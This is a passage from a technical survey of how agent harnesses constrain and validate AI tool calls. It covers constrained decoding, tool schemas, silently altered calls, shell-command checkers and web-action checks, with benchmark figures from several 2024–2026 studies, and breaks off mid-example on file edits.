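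The requests came from MetaTool, a benchmark in which the model chooses from ten tools. Lee used 200 requests in two versions, one with a suitable tool on the list and one without, where the correct answer was `None`. The prompt always explained this option. Three small models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered the requests in English and in Korean under three conditions:

- Free: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
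- One line: the model could write anything, but the program stopped it at the first line break.
- Grammar: the model had one line and could write only one of the ten tool names or `None`.

When no tool on the list was suitable, these percentages of the answers were correct:

| Model and language | Free | One line | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
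| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

Including `None` helped, since 35.5% to 63.5% is much better than zero, but it didn't fully protect the models' ability to decline. Compared with free text, the grammar lowered accuracy on requests with no suitable tool by 8.8 to 29.5 percentage points in four of the six cases and made no clear difference in the other two.

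The smallest model's Korean results show why Lee included the one-line condition. Stopping the model after one line lowered its score by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Comparing free text directly with grammar-constrained output would have shown a drop of only half a point and missed both effects. The grammar helped mostly by making answers readable. Across the study, it turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer before.

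When a suitable tool was available, the grammar raised the percentage of correct answers in all six cases:

| Model and language | Free | One line | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

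Averaged over both kinds of request, accuracy was 7.7 points higher than with free text. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary call does, which is little for a weather lookup but more for a payment. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it named two tools. Stopping the 4B model after one line was enough to raise its English score from 12.9% to 66.6%, so its longer answers probably often mentioned other tools.

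These are very small models from one family, and Lee gave them plain text to continue instead of using the chat format they were trained for. In the chat format, they often began by repeating the end of the prompt, as in `tool: None`, which is a correct answer, but the grammar doesn't allow it to start with `tool`. For the 1.7B model, the forbidden first tokens typically had almost all the probability, so the mask left only very unlikely tokens. In an exploratory analysis, removing up to about 0.48 of the probability made little difference, but the harm rose steeply beyond that. Allowing `tool: ` before the answer would avoid this particular conflict.

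A constraint can also stop a model from calling tools. Janghoon Lee cites a study by Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) in which every open model stopped calling tools when a JSON schema applied to its whole reply. Qwen-type models open a tool call with an angle bracket, which the schema didn't allow at any point.

### Calls to web services

The case for constraints is stronger when the permitted values are numerous, exact and easy to misremember. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models on completing JavaScript code that sends a request to a web service. Each request needs a method (such as GET or POST), an address and a set of parameters. The main test had 395 tasks, one for each operation offered by Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. A second test had 28 tasks based on real code from GitHub.

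Services like these publish a specification in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format, and Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that translates it into regular expressions. Once the model has written the method, the expressions allow only an address that accepts that method, then only the parameters for that address, and then only values of the right type.

Parameters can come in any order, but each can appear only once and the required ones must be present. An ordinary finite automaton would need a separate state for every combination of parameters already used, which for 20 parameters means over a million states. Maninger and colleagues therefore used extended regular expressions, which can test whether an earlier part of the pattern has matched, and built their own engine to apply them. The engine slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10.

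On the main test, unconstrained models wrote a correct request 13% of the time on average, and 31% of their requests used a method and address that didn't exist. With the constraints, 28% were correct and none used a nonexistent address. When the starting code already contained the right method and address, so that the model only had to fill in the parameters, the share of correct requests rose from 26% to 57%. The share with invented parameters fell from 39% to zero. (The averages leave out models that produced no working code at all, so they don't always cover the same models.)

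The constraints worked as guaranteed and roughly doubled the success rate, but 72% of the complete requests were still wrong. A request can use a valid address for the wrong operation or put the wrong value in a valid parameter. The share of code that ran also fell, from 92% to 81% for complete requests and from 98% to 85% for parameters alone, possibly because masking pushed the models into text they would rarely write.

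Without constraints, the models did better on the tasks from GitHub, getting 47% of complete requests right, and the constraints helped less. With constraints, six of 23 models did worse on complete requests, and three did worse on parameters. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones probably invent fewer addresses and would gain less from the constraints.

Maninger and colleagues also tried putting the relevant parts of the specification in the prompt instead of enforcing them. This raised the share of complete requests that were correct from 13% to 22%, but it barely helped with parameters alone, because the models tended to use optional parameters just because they were listed. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which makes a response easier for people to read and was irrelevant to the tasks. Using both methods gave the best result on complete requests, and one model reached 67%.

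### Do constraints harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict output formats could lower scores on reasoning tasks, although they sometimes raised scores on classification tasks, where a fixed list of answers prevents some mistakes. The models in that study are now old, and Nguyen and colleagues have since found errors in its prompts. Two versions of one task asked for one of "four" choices but listed seven.

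Later work separates two possible causes. Asking for JSON gives the model an extra task while it solves the problem, and enforcing JSON limits which tokens it can write. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science and logic questions, and some of the models on writing too. For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the questions by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, the effect already appeared when the prompt only asked for the format. Adding examples or a full description of the format didn't remove most of the loss.

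Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when asked for a format. Enforcing the format usually didn't hurt their scores either, but GPT-5.4 nano scored 59.4 points lower on mathematics when the program enforced XML. Enforcing JSON raised its score by 2.2 points.

Luv Verma reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. Three open models solved 200 school mathematics problems, with these percentages correct:

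| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Here the request helped two of the models, and enforcement did most of the damage, although nearly all of it fell on Llama-3.1-8B.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. On the harder mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues used, asking for JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points, and enforcing JSON lowered it by another 6.5. On Luv Verma's problems, asking raised its accuracy by 4.2 points and enforcing lowered it by 1.2. Even for one model, asking for JSON can help or hurt depending on the problems and the prompt. Neither study's average reliably predicts the effect on another system, so a developer has to test the model and schema they will use.

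The dispute may matter less for agents, because the loss arises when the model has to work out its answer inside the required format, and an action such as `click[12]` is too short to contain any reasoning. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can determine which answers are possible as well as how the model writes them. Janghoon Lee designed the tool study to cover that case.

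### Reasoning first, then the constraint

A simple way to avoid the problem is to leave the reasoning unconstrained and apply the pattern only to the answer. Lee and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, the model answered in ordinary text and then reformatted its answer in a second call. In the other, it used a separate thinking phase before writing its reply. Both recovered most of the lost accuracy.

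Nguyen and colleagues proposed doing it in a single call. Their method, In-Writing, lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and then masks every token that doesn't fit the pattern. They first used two triggers, an opening brace (which starts a JSON record) and the token that ends the text. But a brace can also appear in the middle of a calculation, where it triggers the constraint and cuts the reasoning short. On the mathematics set GSM8K, using both triggers lowered accuracy by more than 30% compared with using only the end token. With only the end token as the trigger, the model finishes its reasoning before the program makes it add a JSON record with the answer, which adds 5 to 20 tokens.

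On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B got 66.2% right in free text, 48.9% when the whole reply had to be JSON, and 77.9% with In-Writing. Accuracy fell with JSON even though the format included a field for step-by-step reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 82.7%, 84.2% and 86.9%, so constraining the whole reply didn't lower its accuracy.

In-Writing used the same reasoning as the free-text condition, so its improvement doesn't show that the models reasoned better. In the free-text condition, a program searched for a phrase such as "answer is:" and missed correct answers in other wordings. The constraint put those answers in a form a program could read, much as Janghoon Lee's grammar did.

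This approach suits agents because most of them reason before they act. In AgentBench's database task, In-Writing would have made GPT-4 add the missing `Action` line before it could stop. But even after reasoning freely, the model can choose only an option that the final pattern allows. If that pattern contains only tool names, the model has to call a tool even when it has concluded that none of them fits.

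### An automaton for a whole plan

An automaton can also control the order of an agent's actions. An early example, *Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024), uses one to plan chains of image and text tools. A tool that adds colour to a picture can't take a paragraph as input, so the developer writes a grammar that specifies what each tool accepts and produces. The harness converts the grammar into a pushdown automaton, which it needs because some tools take two inputs, each with its own chain of earlier steps.

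At each step, the harness finds the choices the automaton permits, lists them in the prompt, and asks the model to pick one. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. Each tool can appear only once in a plan, so the planner can run out of suitable tools. When that happens, the harness goes back to an earlier step and tries another branch.

Without the automaton or any examples, 53% of GPT-4's plans were valid, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 2. With the automaton, all the plans were valid, but they weren't necessarily good. On tasks with text output, GPT-4's plans scored 0.51 with the automaton, compared with 0.63 when the prompt contained only examples of good plans.

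### Checks that remain

An action still needs a full match before execution, even with constrained decoding. If the model reaches its token limit halfway through an action, the action is incomplete even if every token so far was allowed. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of readable answers from ordinary constrained decoding depended on the token limit.

Rules that connect several fields usually need separate code. A typical schema can require two correctly formatted dates, but it can't require the return flight to be later than the outbound one. Maninger and colleagues' constraints can enforce some connections, such as which parameters belong to which address, but they can't control the value of a variable that the program sets elsewhere.

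Facts about the current state also need a fresh check. Even if the harness compiles a new pattern for each page, the page may change while the model is writing. Other facts, such as whether a flight still has seats, are available only from the service.

The method works only partly or not at all with some models, because their providers don't let outside programs control the tokens. Maninger and colleagues couldn't apply their patterns to GPT-4o for this reason. When Lee and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the providers' services could enforce JSON but not XML, Markdown or LaTeX. With such models, the harness has to test the finished text and send an error message if it doesn't match the pattern.

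## Tool schemas: usable calls refused and wrong calls accepted

A tool schema specifies a tool's name, its arguments and the values each argument can take. When the harness checks a call against the schema, it can make the same two errors as with any other pattern. It can refuse a call whose meaning is clear, or accept a correctly formatted call with the wrong content.

### One action, several schemas

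Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, gave models the same tasks and the same possible actions, and changed only the schema. Their simulated environment has 168 operations in 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation, and 2,748 requests. In the original ("native") schema, a call to the heating looks like this:

```
set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)
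```

A program rewrote the tools in 31 ways. In the "fully merged" version, the 13 heating tools become one tool called `execute`, and the old tool name becomes the value of an argument:

```
execute(operation="set_thermostat",
        set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
        set_thermostat::mode="heat",
        set_thermostat::temperature=21)
```

Other versions split a tool by numeric range, with one thermostat tool for temperatures below 20 and another for 20 and above. Some spread a single action over several calls that open a transaction, set each value and confirm.

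To run a call, an adapter decodes it back into a native action. For the merged tool, it reads `operation` to find the native tool and removes the prefix from each argument name. Both calls above therefore set the same thermostat to the same temperature. A run succeeds only if it executes exactly the required native actions.

The harness normally refused any call that didn't fit the current schema and returned an error, and the model could then try again. Under this rule, merging the tools lowered the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 77% to 7%. The newer Qwen3.5-27B lost only one point, but other changes still affected newer models. The scores of two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, varied by 32 points between equivalent schemas.

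Most refusals on merged tools occurred because the older models called `set_thermostat` directly, as if it were a tool. The name still appeared in the schema, but as a permitted value of `operation`. The harness refused 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls on the merged schema, typically for this reason.

### Refusing the call or running it

Liu and colleagues also ran the tasks with a tolerant harness. If a call broke the schema but the adapter could still decode it, the harness executed the native action. These are the success rates in per cent for the four models that gained most on merged tools (the last column adds the reported gain to the strict score):

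| Model | Native tools | Merged, strict | Merged, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | 7 | 76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 36 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 36 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77 | 55 | 70 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points, so the check had caused nearly all of its loss, and the model had been choosing the right actions almost as often as it did with the native tools.

Tolerance made little difference to the newest models, which rarely wrote a call in the wrong form. For the two Qwen3.5 models in this comparison and Gemma 4 12B, it added at most 2 points on any schema. Gemma had a different problem with merged tools, looping until it reached the turn limit.

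In some cases the strict harness did better. Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher with refusals and retries on a schema that sorted all 168 operations into 12 merged tools. Qwen2.5-32B scored 11 points higher on a schema that required the model to look up a tool's argument names before using it. A likely reason is the scoring rule, under which running a single wrong action fails the whole task, while a refusal lets the model look again. On the second schema, a refusal also gives the model a reason to look up an argument name it has guessed.

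Strict schemas probably work well only if the model gets an error message when a call is refused. On four existing benchmarks, Liu and colleagues used a harness that dropped invalid calls without sending an error message or allowing a retry. Under these conditions, merging the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, from 73% to 6%. The same model lost one point in the simulated environment, where it received errors and could try again. The tasks also differed, so the missing messages may not explain the whole drop.

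### When a harness may guess

Designers of internet protocols have long faced the same choice. An old rule, the robustness principle, is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, argue against applying it too widely. If existing receivers silently accept an error, senders have no reason to fix it, and new receivers have to accept it too. Thomson and Schinazi recommend sending an explicit error message to whoever made the mistake.

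Their advice depends on the sender being able to change. An agent can change its next call within seconds, which favours refusal. But the model's tendency to make the mistake remains until someone retrains it, so the harness may have to refuse the same kind of call in every session.

Tolerance during training can also prevent a model from learning the interface. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the transaction schema and then tested it on the look-up schema, which it hadn't trained on. If the training environment had refused invalid calls, the model succeeded in 49% of tasks, whether or not the refusals included an explanation. If the environment had executed them, it succeeded in 9%, hardly better than the 7% before training. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

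A harness can accept more calls without guessing what they mean. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish a protocol that explicitly allows several forms from one in which the receiver has to infer what the sender meant. The merged heating tool's developer could declare `set_thermostat(...)` an official second form, with a fixed, testable translation. Like removing a code fence, this translation changes only the wrapping.

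Explaining the format may be even easier. Adding one sentence about the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 36% to 64%, and constrained decoding of the first call raised it to 65%.

A harder case is when the agent calls the thermostat tool for temperatures below 20 but passes a temperature of 22. Either the tool or the number is wrong, and the harness has no way to determine which. Whether it should correct one of them anyway depends on what the tool does.

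The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains the MCP standard, describes four hints that a server can attach to a tool. They state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. They suggest different rules for guessing:

- For a tool that only reads, such as a weather lookup, a guess is usually acceptable if the harness reports which call it ran. The exception is a query that could send private data to the wrong service.
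- For a change that the user can easily undo, such as a thermostat setting, the harness can use a fixed translation but should return an ambiguous call to the model.
- For deletions, payments and messages to other people, it should refuse any call that needs a guess.

The hint about repetition doesn't help here, because deleting a file twice may be no worse than deleting it once, but it can still be the wrong file. The hints also come from the server and can be false, so the harness should rely on them only if they come from a trusted server. If a tool has no hints, the standard treats it as destructive by default.

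*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a compromise in which the harness refuses an invalid call and passes a list of its faults to a repair module, which has a limited number of attempts to fix it. The harness checks the repaired call before running it, but still only for required fields, types and permitted values. A call can therefore pass even if the repair module has filled in a missing city with the wrong one.

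### A valid call about the wrong city

*RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses the term "silent error" for a wrong value that fits the schema. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, inserted such errors into the calls of agents working with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, the harness changed one argument and executed the call. For example, it replaced London with Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or substituted another patient's identifier. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call.

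Gurram paired each of these runs with a normal run of the same task by the same model. This gave 1,085 pairs from seven models, with 175 pairs per model except for o3-mini, which had 35. A program scored every run by checking which calls were executed, with which values, and whether the answer agreed with the data the correct call would return.

| | Pairs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change |
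|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Calls ran cleanly | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The second row covers pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and had no calls fail validation. It shows the damage more clearly because in many of the other pairs the altered call never ran. But Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change, so their 44.7-point difference isn't an estimate for all tasks.

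In this group, the models solved 277 tasks in the normal runs and failed 186 of those after the change. Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from solved to failed. In 157 of these, the agent never made the call again with the right value.

In the group with clean calls, 91 of the 277 tasks still ended correctly. The scoring normally required a correct call, so the agent probably detected the problem and called the tool again in about a third of these cases. Gurram's description of recovery as rare may therefore be slightly too harsh. Recovery may be harder when the model itself makes the mistake. In this experiment the model had written the right value, so the unexpected result gave it some evidence of a problem.

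The test didn't show whether two of the models were robust, because they often executed no tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 2.9, but Gemini executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. GPT-4o mini executed no call in 95 runs, and in 79 it wrote at least one call that failed validation. These failures were partly due to the harness, which never gave the models the tools' argument schemas. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

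The models are old, the tools were simulated, and each condition had one run per task, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Two other results are probably more general:

- Format errors gave no warning of wrong values. A monitor that stopped the agent at its second validation or tool error was triggered in 3.2% of altered runs and 3.5% of normal runs of the same tasks.
- A weak scoring method can hide the damage. A panel of three language models, which judged the answers against descriptions of the tasks, put the increase in errors at 2.5 points instead of 22.0.

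Gurram suggests comparing the arguments with details in the user's request, such as the city or patient it names. This resembles the WebShop harness that blocked a purchase until the agent had selected the requested colour and size. In a replay of stored runs, the comparison separated altered runs from normal ones, but the test was easy because the injection had created exactly the mismatch that the check detects.

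### Rules missing from the schema

Some wrong values pass only because the schema is incomplete. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of web services. Only 15.2% declared a list of allowed values, a pattern, a format or a numerical limit that a program could check.

One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level `vp` at companies within a range of sizes. It returned none for `vice_president` and reported no error. When the size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range.

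Li and colleagues then sent altered values to services from 27 vendors, leaving out of the count any that a service understood correctly. If the schema contained the rule, all 111 bad values produced an error. If the rule appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. (Nearly all the errors came from the checker of Monid, a company with which the authors are affiliated.)

Agents rarely recover from an empty result that looks normal. In 94 runs that ended with no results, the agent tried another value in 11 and never found one that worked. One field's description gave only one of its 18 accepted terms as an example, and twelve models failed on all 88 attempts to use the field. After Li and colleagues listed the terms in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

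If such a list is incomplete, a strict check will refuse some usable calls. Li and colleagues found the accepted terms by trial and error, so they may have missed some. An incomplete description can also keep a model from using an accepted term. One car-search service described a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts. The calls were valid but returned plausible cars of the wrong kind.

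### Calls that change on the way to the program

Gurram deliberately altered calls after the model had written them, but ordinary harnesses sometimes alter them by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, define a changed call as one where the program receives a different action from the one the model's text expresses. The change is silent if the result sent back to the agent contains no error flag and no message about parsing or quotation marks.

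A shell command can pass through the harness, a wrapper program, the shell and the operating system before it reaches its target, and several of these may re-parse it. On some Windows setups, this removes the quotation marks from `console.log("test")`, so the target receives `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable called `test`.

Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made for six developers on Windows. To avoid running the commands again, they replaced the receiving program with one that only recorded what arrived. They identified 11,982 calls at risk of being altered on the way because of features such as long text, pairs of backslashes or embedded quotation marks. Of these, 1,199 arrived altered (10.0% of the calls at risk and about 2.5% of all calls).

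Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of its at-risk calls, by cutting very long commands short or merging pairs of backslashes. Every shortened command that ran produced an error. Of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran, 535 (80.7%) gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The errors that did appear were often misleading. The developers' sessions contained 426 parse errors from Bash or Python, and in 306 of them the model's text was valid until something changed it on the way to the interpreter. The agent received these as errors in its own text, so a model told to correct the call would be trying to fix text that was already right.

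The problem depends heavily on the platform. On Linux, every command that a harness passed to Bash as a single argument arrived unchanged, including 161,214 calls from developers outside the main sample. Harnesses that instead escaped commands or typed them into an interactive shell did change calls on Linux. All ten harnesses in the study changed calls on at least one platform.

The proposed repair, INTACT, sends the command by a route that the faulty step doesn't parse. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it writes the command to a file and has the shell read the file. If no safe route exists, it refuses the call and returns the reason. For example, the Windows shell `cmd.exe` stops reading at the first line break, so INTACT refuses multi-line commands there.

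To test INTACT, Yang and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from failed benchmark tasks. With INTACT, 137 of the 173 failures that involved a changed call became successes (79.2%). None of the 187 failures without a changed call became a success, which is good evidence that the repair fixed only the route. In daily use with Claude Code, INTACT added about 4 milliseconds per call. Showing agents both the text they had sent and the text that had arrived made no significant difference, probably because they couldn't change the route themselves.

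A harness that uses such a repair must still apply its permission rules to the original command. The rewritten command only makes the shell read a file, so checking it against a pattern would not show what will run.

### What the share of valid calls measures

The share of calls that fit the schema measures how well a model can use a particular interface. It helps predict how many refusals and retries that interface will cause, but it is a weaker guide to task success. Liu and colleagues gave models 36 simple instructions for each schema and recorded how often they executed an action without a refusal. They ranked the schemas by this share and by success on the full tasks. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.72 for a ranking based on 36 of the actual tasks. On the transaction schema, Qwen3-4B followed the format for 97% of the simple instructions but completed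 28% of the tasks.

A model can choose actions well and still have a low share of valid calls, as Qwen3-30B-A3B did on merged tools. In Gurram's 376 pairs with clean calls, every call in the altered runs was valid, yet 71.0% of those runs ended with the wrong result. The share also leaves out tasks where the model should have called a tool and didn't, and a check inside the harness can't detect changes made to a call later on its way to the tool. A developer who reports the share should also report how many tasks had no executed call and how often the values that reached the tool matched the user's request.

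## A deterministic checker for shell commands and file edits

A shell command has no schema. Thousands of programs can run from a command line, each with its own options, and no single document lists the valid combinations. mini-SWE-agent's harness runs whatever is in the code block and relies on the shell to report errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how much a harness could check shell commands and file edits beforehand without calling another model.

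### Three outcomes

Althoubi sorts actions by what happened when the agent tried them:

- Success: the action had the intended effect.
- Clean failure: the harness refused the action or it didn't take effect, and the agent can find this out and try again.
- Silent failure: the action took effect in the wrong way or the wrong place, and nothing raised an error.

Silent failures are hard to count afterwards because they leave few signs. If an edit damages part of a file that no test covers, all the tests still pass. Althoubi therefore had the correct finished file for each edit before any program tried to apply it, and could check the result by comparing the two files. Althoubi also established in advance whether each command was valid.

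The checker is designed to catch the mistakes of a well-meaning agent, not to stop a hostile one. It also relies on the action being executed exactly as it was checked, which doesn't always happen. Yang and colleagues found commands that were altered before they reached the program, and these would have passed a check on the original text.

Nor does the checker judge whether an action is a good idea. It would pass `rm -rf ~`, the command that deletes the user's home directory. (*CARE* (2026), which screens commands for danger, makes the same point about shell parsers in general.)

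### Three checks on one command

Suppose the agent wants to find the word TODO in the folder `src` and writes:

```
grep -rn --colour TODO src
```

The checker tests three things:

1. Syntax. `bash -n` makes bash read a command without running it. This one passes, but an unclosed quotation mark would fail.
2. Program. `which grep` looks for an installed program with that name. A misspelling such as `gerp` would fail.
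3. Options (often called flags). The checker compares `-rn` and `--colour` with a list of options that it has extracted from grep's help text and manual. If the extraction picked up `--color` but missed the British spelling, the checker objects to a valid command.

For programs with subcommands, such as git, the checker keeps a separate list of options for each subcommand. If it can't extract any options for a program, it lets the command through. Building the list can take almost three seconds, but this happens only once per program. After that, a check typically takes 2.55 milliseconds.

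The syntax check uses bash's own parser, so it always gives the same result as the shell that will run the command. The option list, however, is an incomplete copy of information in the program itself.

Most invalid commands would fail with an error such as "command not found" even if the harness ran them unchecked. Checking first helps most when a command has several parts. For example, `rm -rf build; cmkae ..` deletes the build folder before the shell fails to find a program called `cmkae`. Bash also reads a script piece by piece, so a missing quotation mark on the last line doesn't stop the earlier lines from running. A harness that checks the whole text first can reject it before any part runs.

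### Results on 9,930 commands

Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a collection of short, human-written examples for common tools. Althoubi then altered commands like these to produce 7,944 invalid ones, divided equally among four kinds of error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--this`) and an invalid short option (such as `-x`). The benchmark covers 482 programs.

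| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| Syntax, program and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |

The syntax and program checks made no mistakes, but they could hardly have made any on this benchmark. Althoubi used `bash -n` and `which`, the same tools the checker uses, to confirm that the broken commands were invalid, and valid commands were included only if their programs were installed. The 50.0% also comes from the design, since syntax errors and missing programs make up two of the four equal groups. If real agents mostly get options wrong, the two exact checks will catch much less than half of their errors.

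The 10.0% figure is more informative, because people wrote the valid commands without the checker in mind. All 198 false positives were real options that the extraction had missed. They were spread over 95 programs, with at most eight from any one, so fixing a few badly documented tools wouldn't solve the problem.

An option with one dash and several letters is ambiguous. In `grep`, `-rn` means `-r` and `-n` together, but in `find`, `-name` is a single option. When the checker skipped all such options, false positives fell from 10.0% to 7.0%. The share of errors caught stayed the same, but only because the benchmark contained no errors of this kind. If an agent wrote `find . -nmae '*.py'`, the checker would miss the misspelled option. The rule also doesn't cover `--colour`, Althoubi's example of why a checker should sometimes abstain, because that option has two dashes.

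### How often an alarm would be right

In the benchmark, 97.5% of the full checker's alarms are correct. But 80% of the benchmark's commands are invalid, which would be a terrible record for a real agent. Suppose instead that an agent writes 1,000 commands and 5% of them are invalid:

```
invalid commands:   50    caught:        0.958 × 50  ≈ 48
valid commands:    950    false alarms:  0.100 × 950 = 95

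correct alarms:  48 / (48 + 95) ≈ 34%
```

The checker is as accurate as before, but only about a third of its alarms are now correct. Skipping the ambiguous options raises that share to 42%.

For current agents, 5% is probably too high:

- In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on computer games, between 1.0% and 4.3% of Bash calls failed for six recent models. Some of these were presumably valid commands that ran into a problem, such as a failing test.
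- Of the 47,828 shell calls in Yang and colleagues' sample, only 84 (0.2%) failed with a Bash or Python parse error that the model itself had caused.
- *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) covers agents that build financial models. They made 23,186 tool calls, of which 15 ended in "command not found".
- *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey with some experiments of its own, ran mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four benchmarks. The share of commands with errors such as bad syntax, a missing program or a bad argument rounded to 0.0% on each. This count relied on recognising certain wordings in the error output, so it may have missed some.

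If 1% of commands are invalid, the full checker correctly flags about 10 of every 1,000 commands and wrongly flags 99, so about one flag in eleven is correct.

The false-positive rate could also be lower in practice. The tldr examples demonstrate a tool's options, and an agent that mostly runs `ls -la` and `git status` would presumably use fewer obscure ones. Althoubi's only evidence from a real model was 42 commands and 9 edits by a Claude model, all of them valid, so it can't show how many real errors the checker would catch.

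### When to block and when to warn

Because the checks differ so much in reliability, Althoubi proposes that the harness block commands that fail the syntax or program check, but run commands with an unrecognized option and add a warning. About 7.0% of valid commands would get a warning.

After a false block, the agent may replace a correct option with a wrong one, as LAST-CQ did with some correct database queries. A false warning adds only a line of text, although an agent that sees ten false warnings for every true one may reasonably start to ignore them. A warning doesn't prevent the command's effects, but it gives the agent a reason to inspect the result if the option did something unexpected.

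Althoubi writes that with this arrangement "a wrong block is then impossible", but the paper's own list of limitations includes some exceptions. `bash -n` rejects incomplete fragments of a command. `which` misses aliases, functions defined in the shell, and programs that became available when the session changed its search path. A command that installs a program and then uses it would cause similar trouble:

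```
pip install ruff && ruff check .
```

`ruff` may not be available before this runs. The harness should let such cases through, so even the "exact" checks need code to recognise when they don't apply.

### Checking a web action against the page

A web page gives the harness a better reference than a help text because the browser can list the elements currently on the page. WebOperator, a web agent by Dihan and colleagues, checks each proposed action against this list. If the action can't work, it sends the model feedback for a retry.

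Dihan and colleagues measured the effect of this step on 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, using a simple version of the agent that proposed one action at a time. The success rate rose from 49.0% (76 tasks) to 53.5% (83 tasks), and the average number of actions the agent generated fell from 9.17 to 8.67. Seven tasks is a small gain for a model that samples its actions with some randomness, and the agent solved one fewer task on the map website. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably propose fewer impossible actions.

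A harness can avoid having to check some impossible actions by not offering them. In an earlier step of the same experiment, the harness removed actions that couldn't work at that moment, such as going back when there was no previous page. This raised the number of solved tasks from 74 to 76.

WebOperator tests web addresses in a second tab that shares the user's login, so testing a logout address logs the user out. `bash -n` doesn't have this weakness.

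The agent also predicts which actions will change something permanently. It uses a crude rule that counts a click on a button as destructive unless the button is disabled, opens a pop-up or has a label such as "back" or "search". After the action, the harness checks whether the browser sent any requests of a type that normally changes data on the server. Only about 37% of the predictions were correct by this test.

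If the harness blocked every such action, the agent could never submit a form. WebOperator instead postpones these actions and tries reversible ones first. Because a flagged action is only delayed, the check can be useful even if most of its flags are false positives.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

For files, Althoubi compared four ways of writing an edit:

- Search and replace: the agent quotes the old text and gives the new text.
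- Unified diff: the agent marks the removed and added lines and quotes a few unchanged lines around them.
- Line range: the agent gives line numbers and the text to put there.
- Whole function: the agent names a function and gives its new version.

The difference matters when the file has changed since the agent last read it. Suppose the agent read this part of a Python file:

```
10  timeout = 30
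11  retries = 3
12  verbose = False
```

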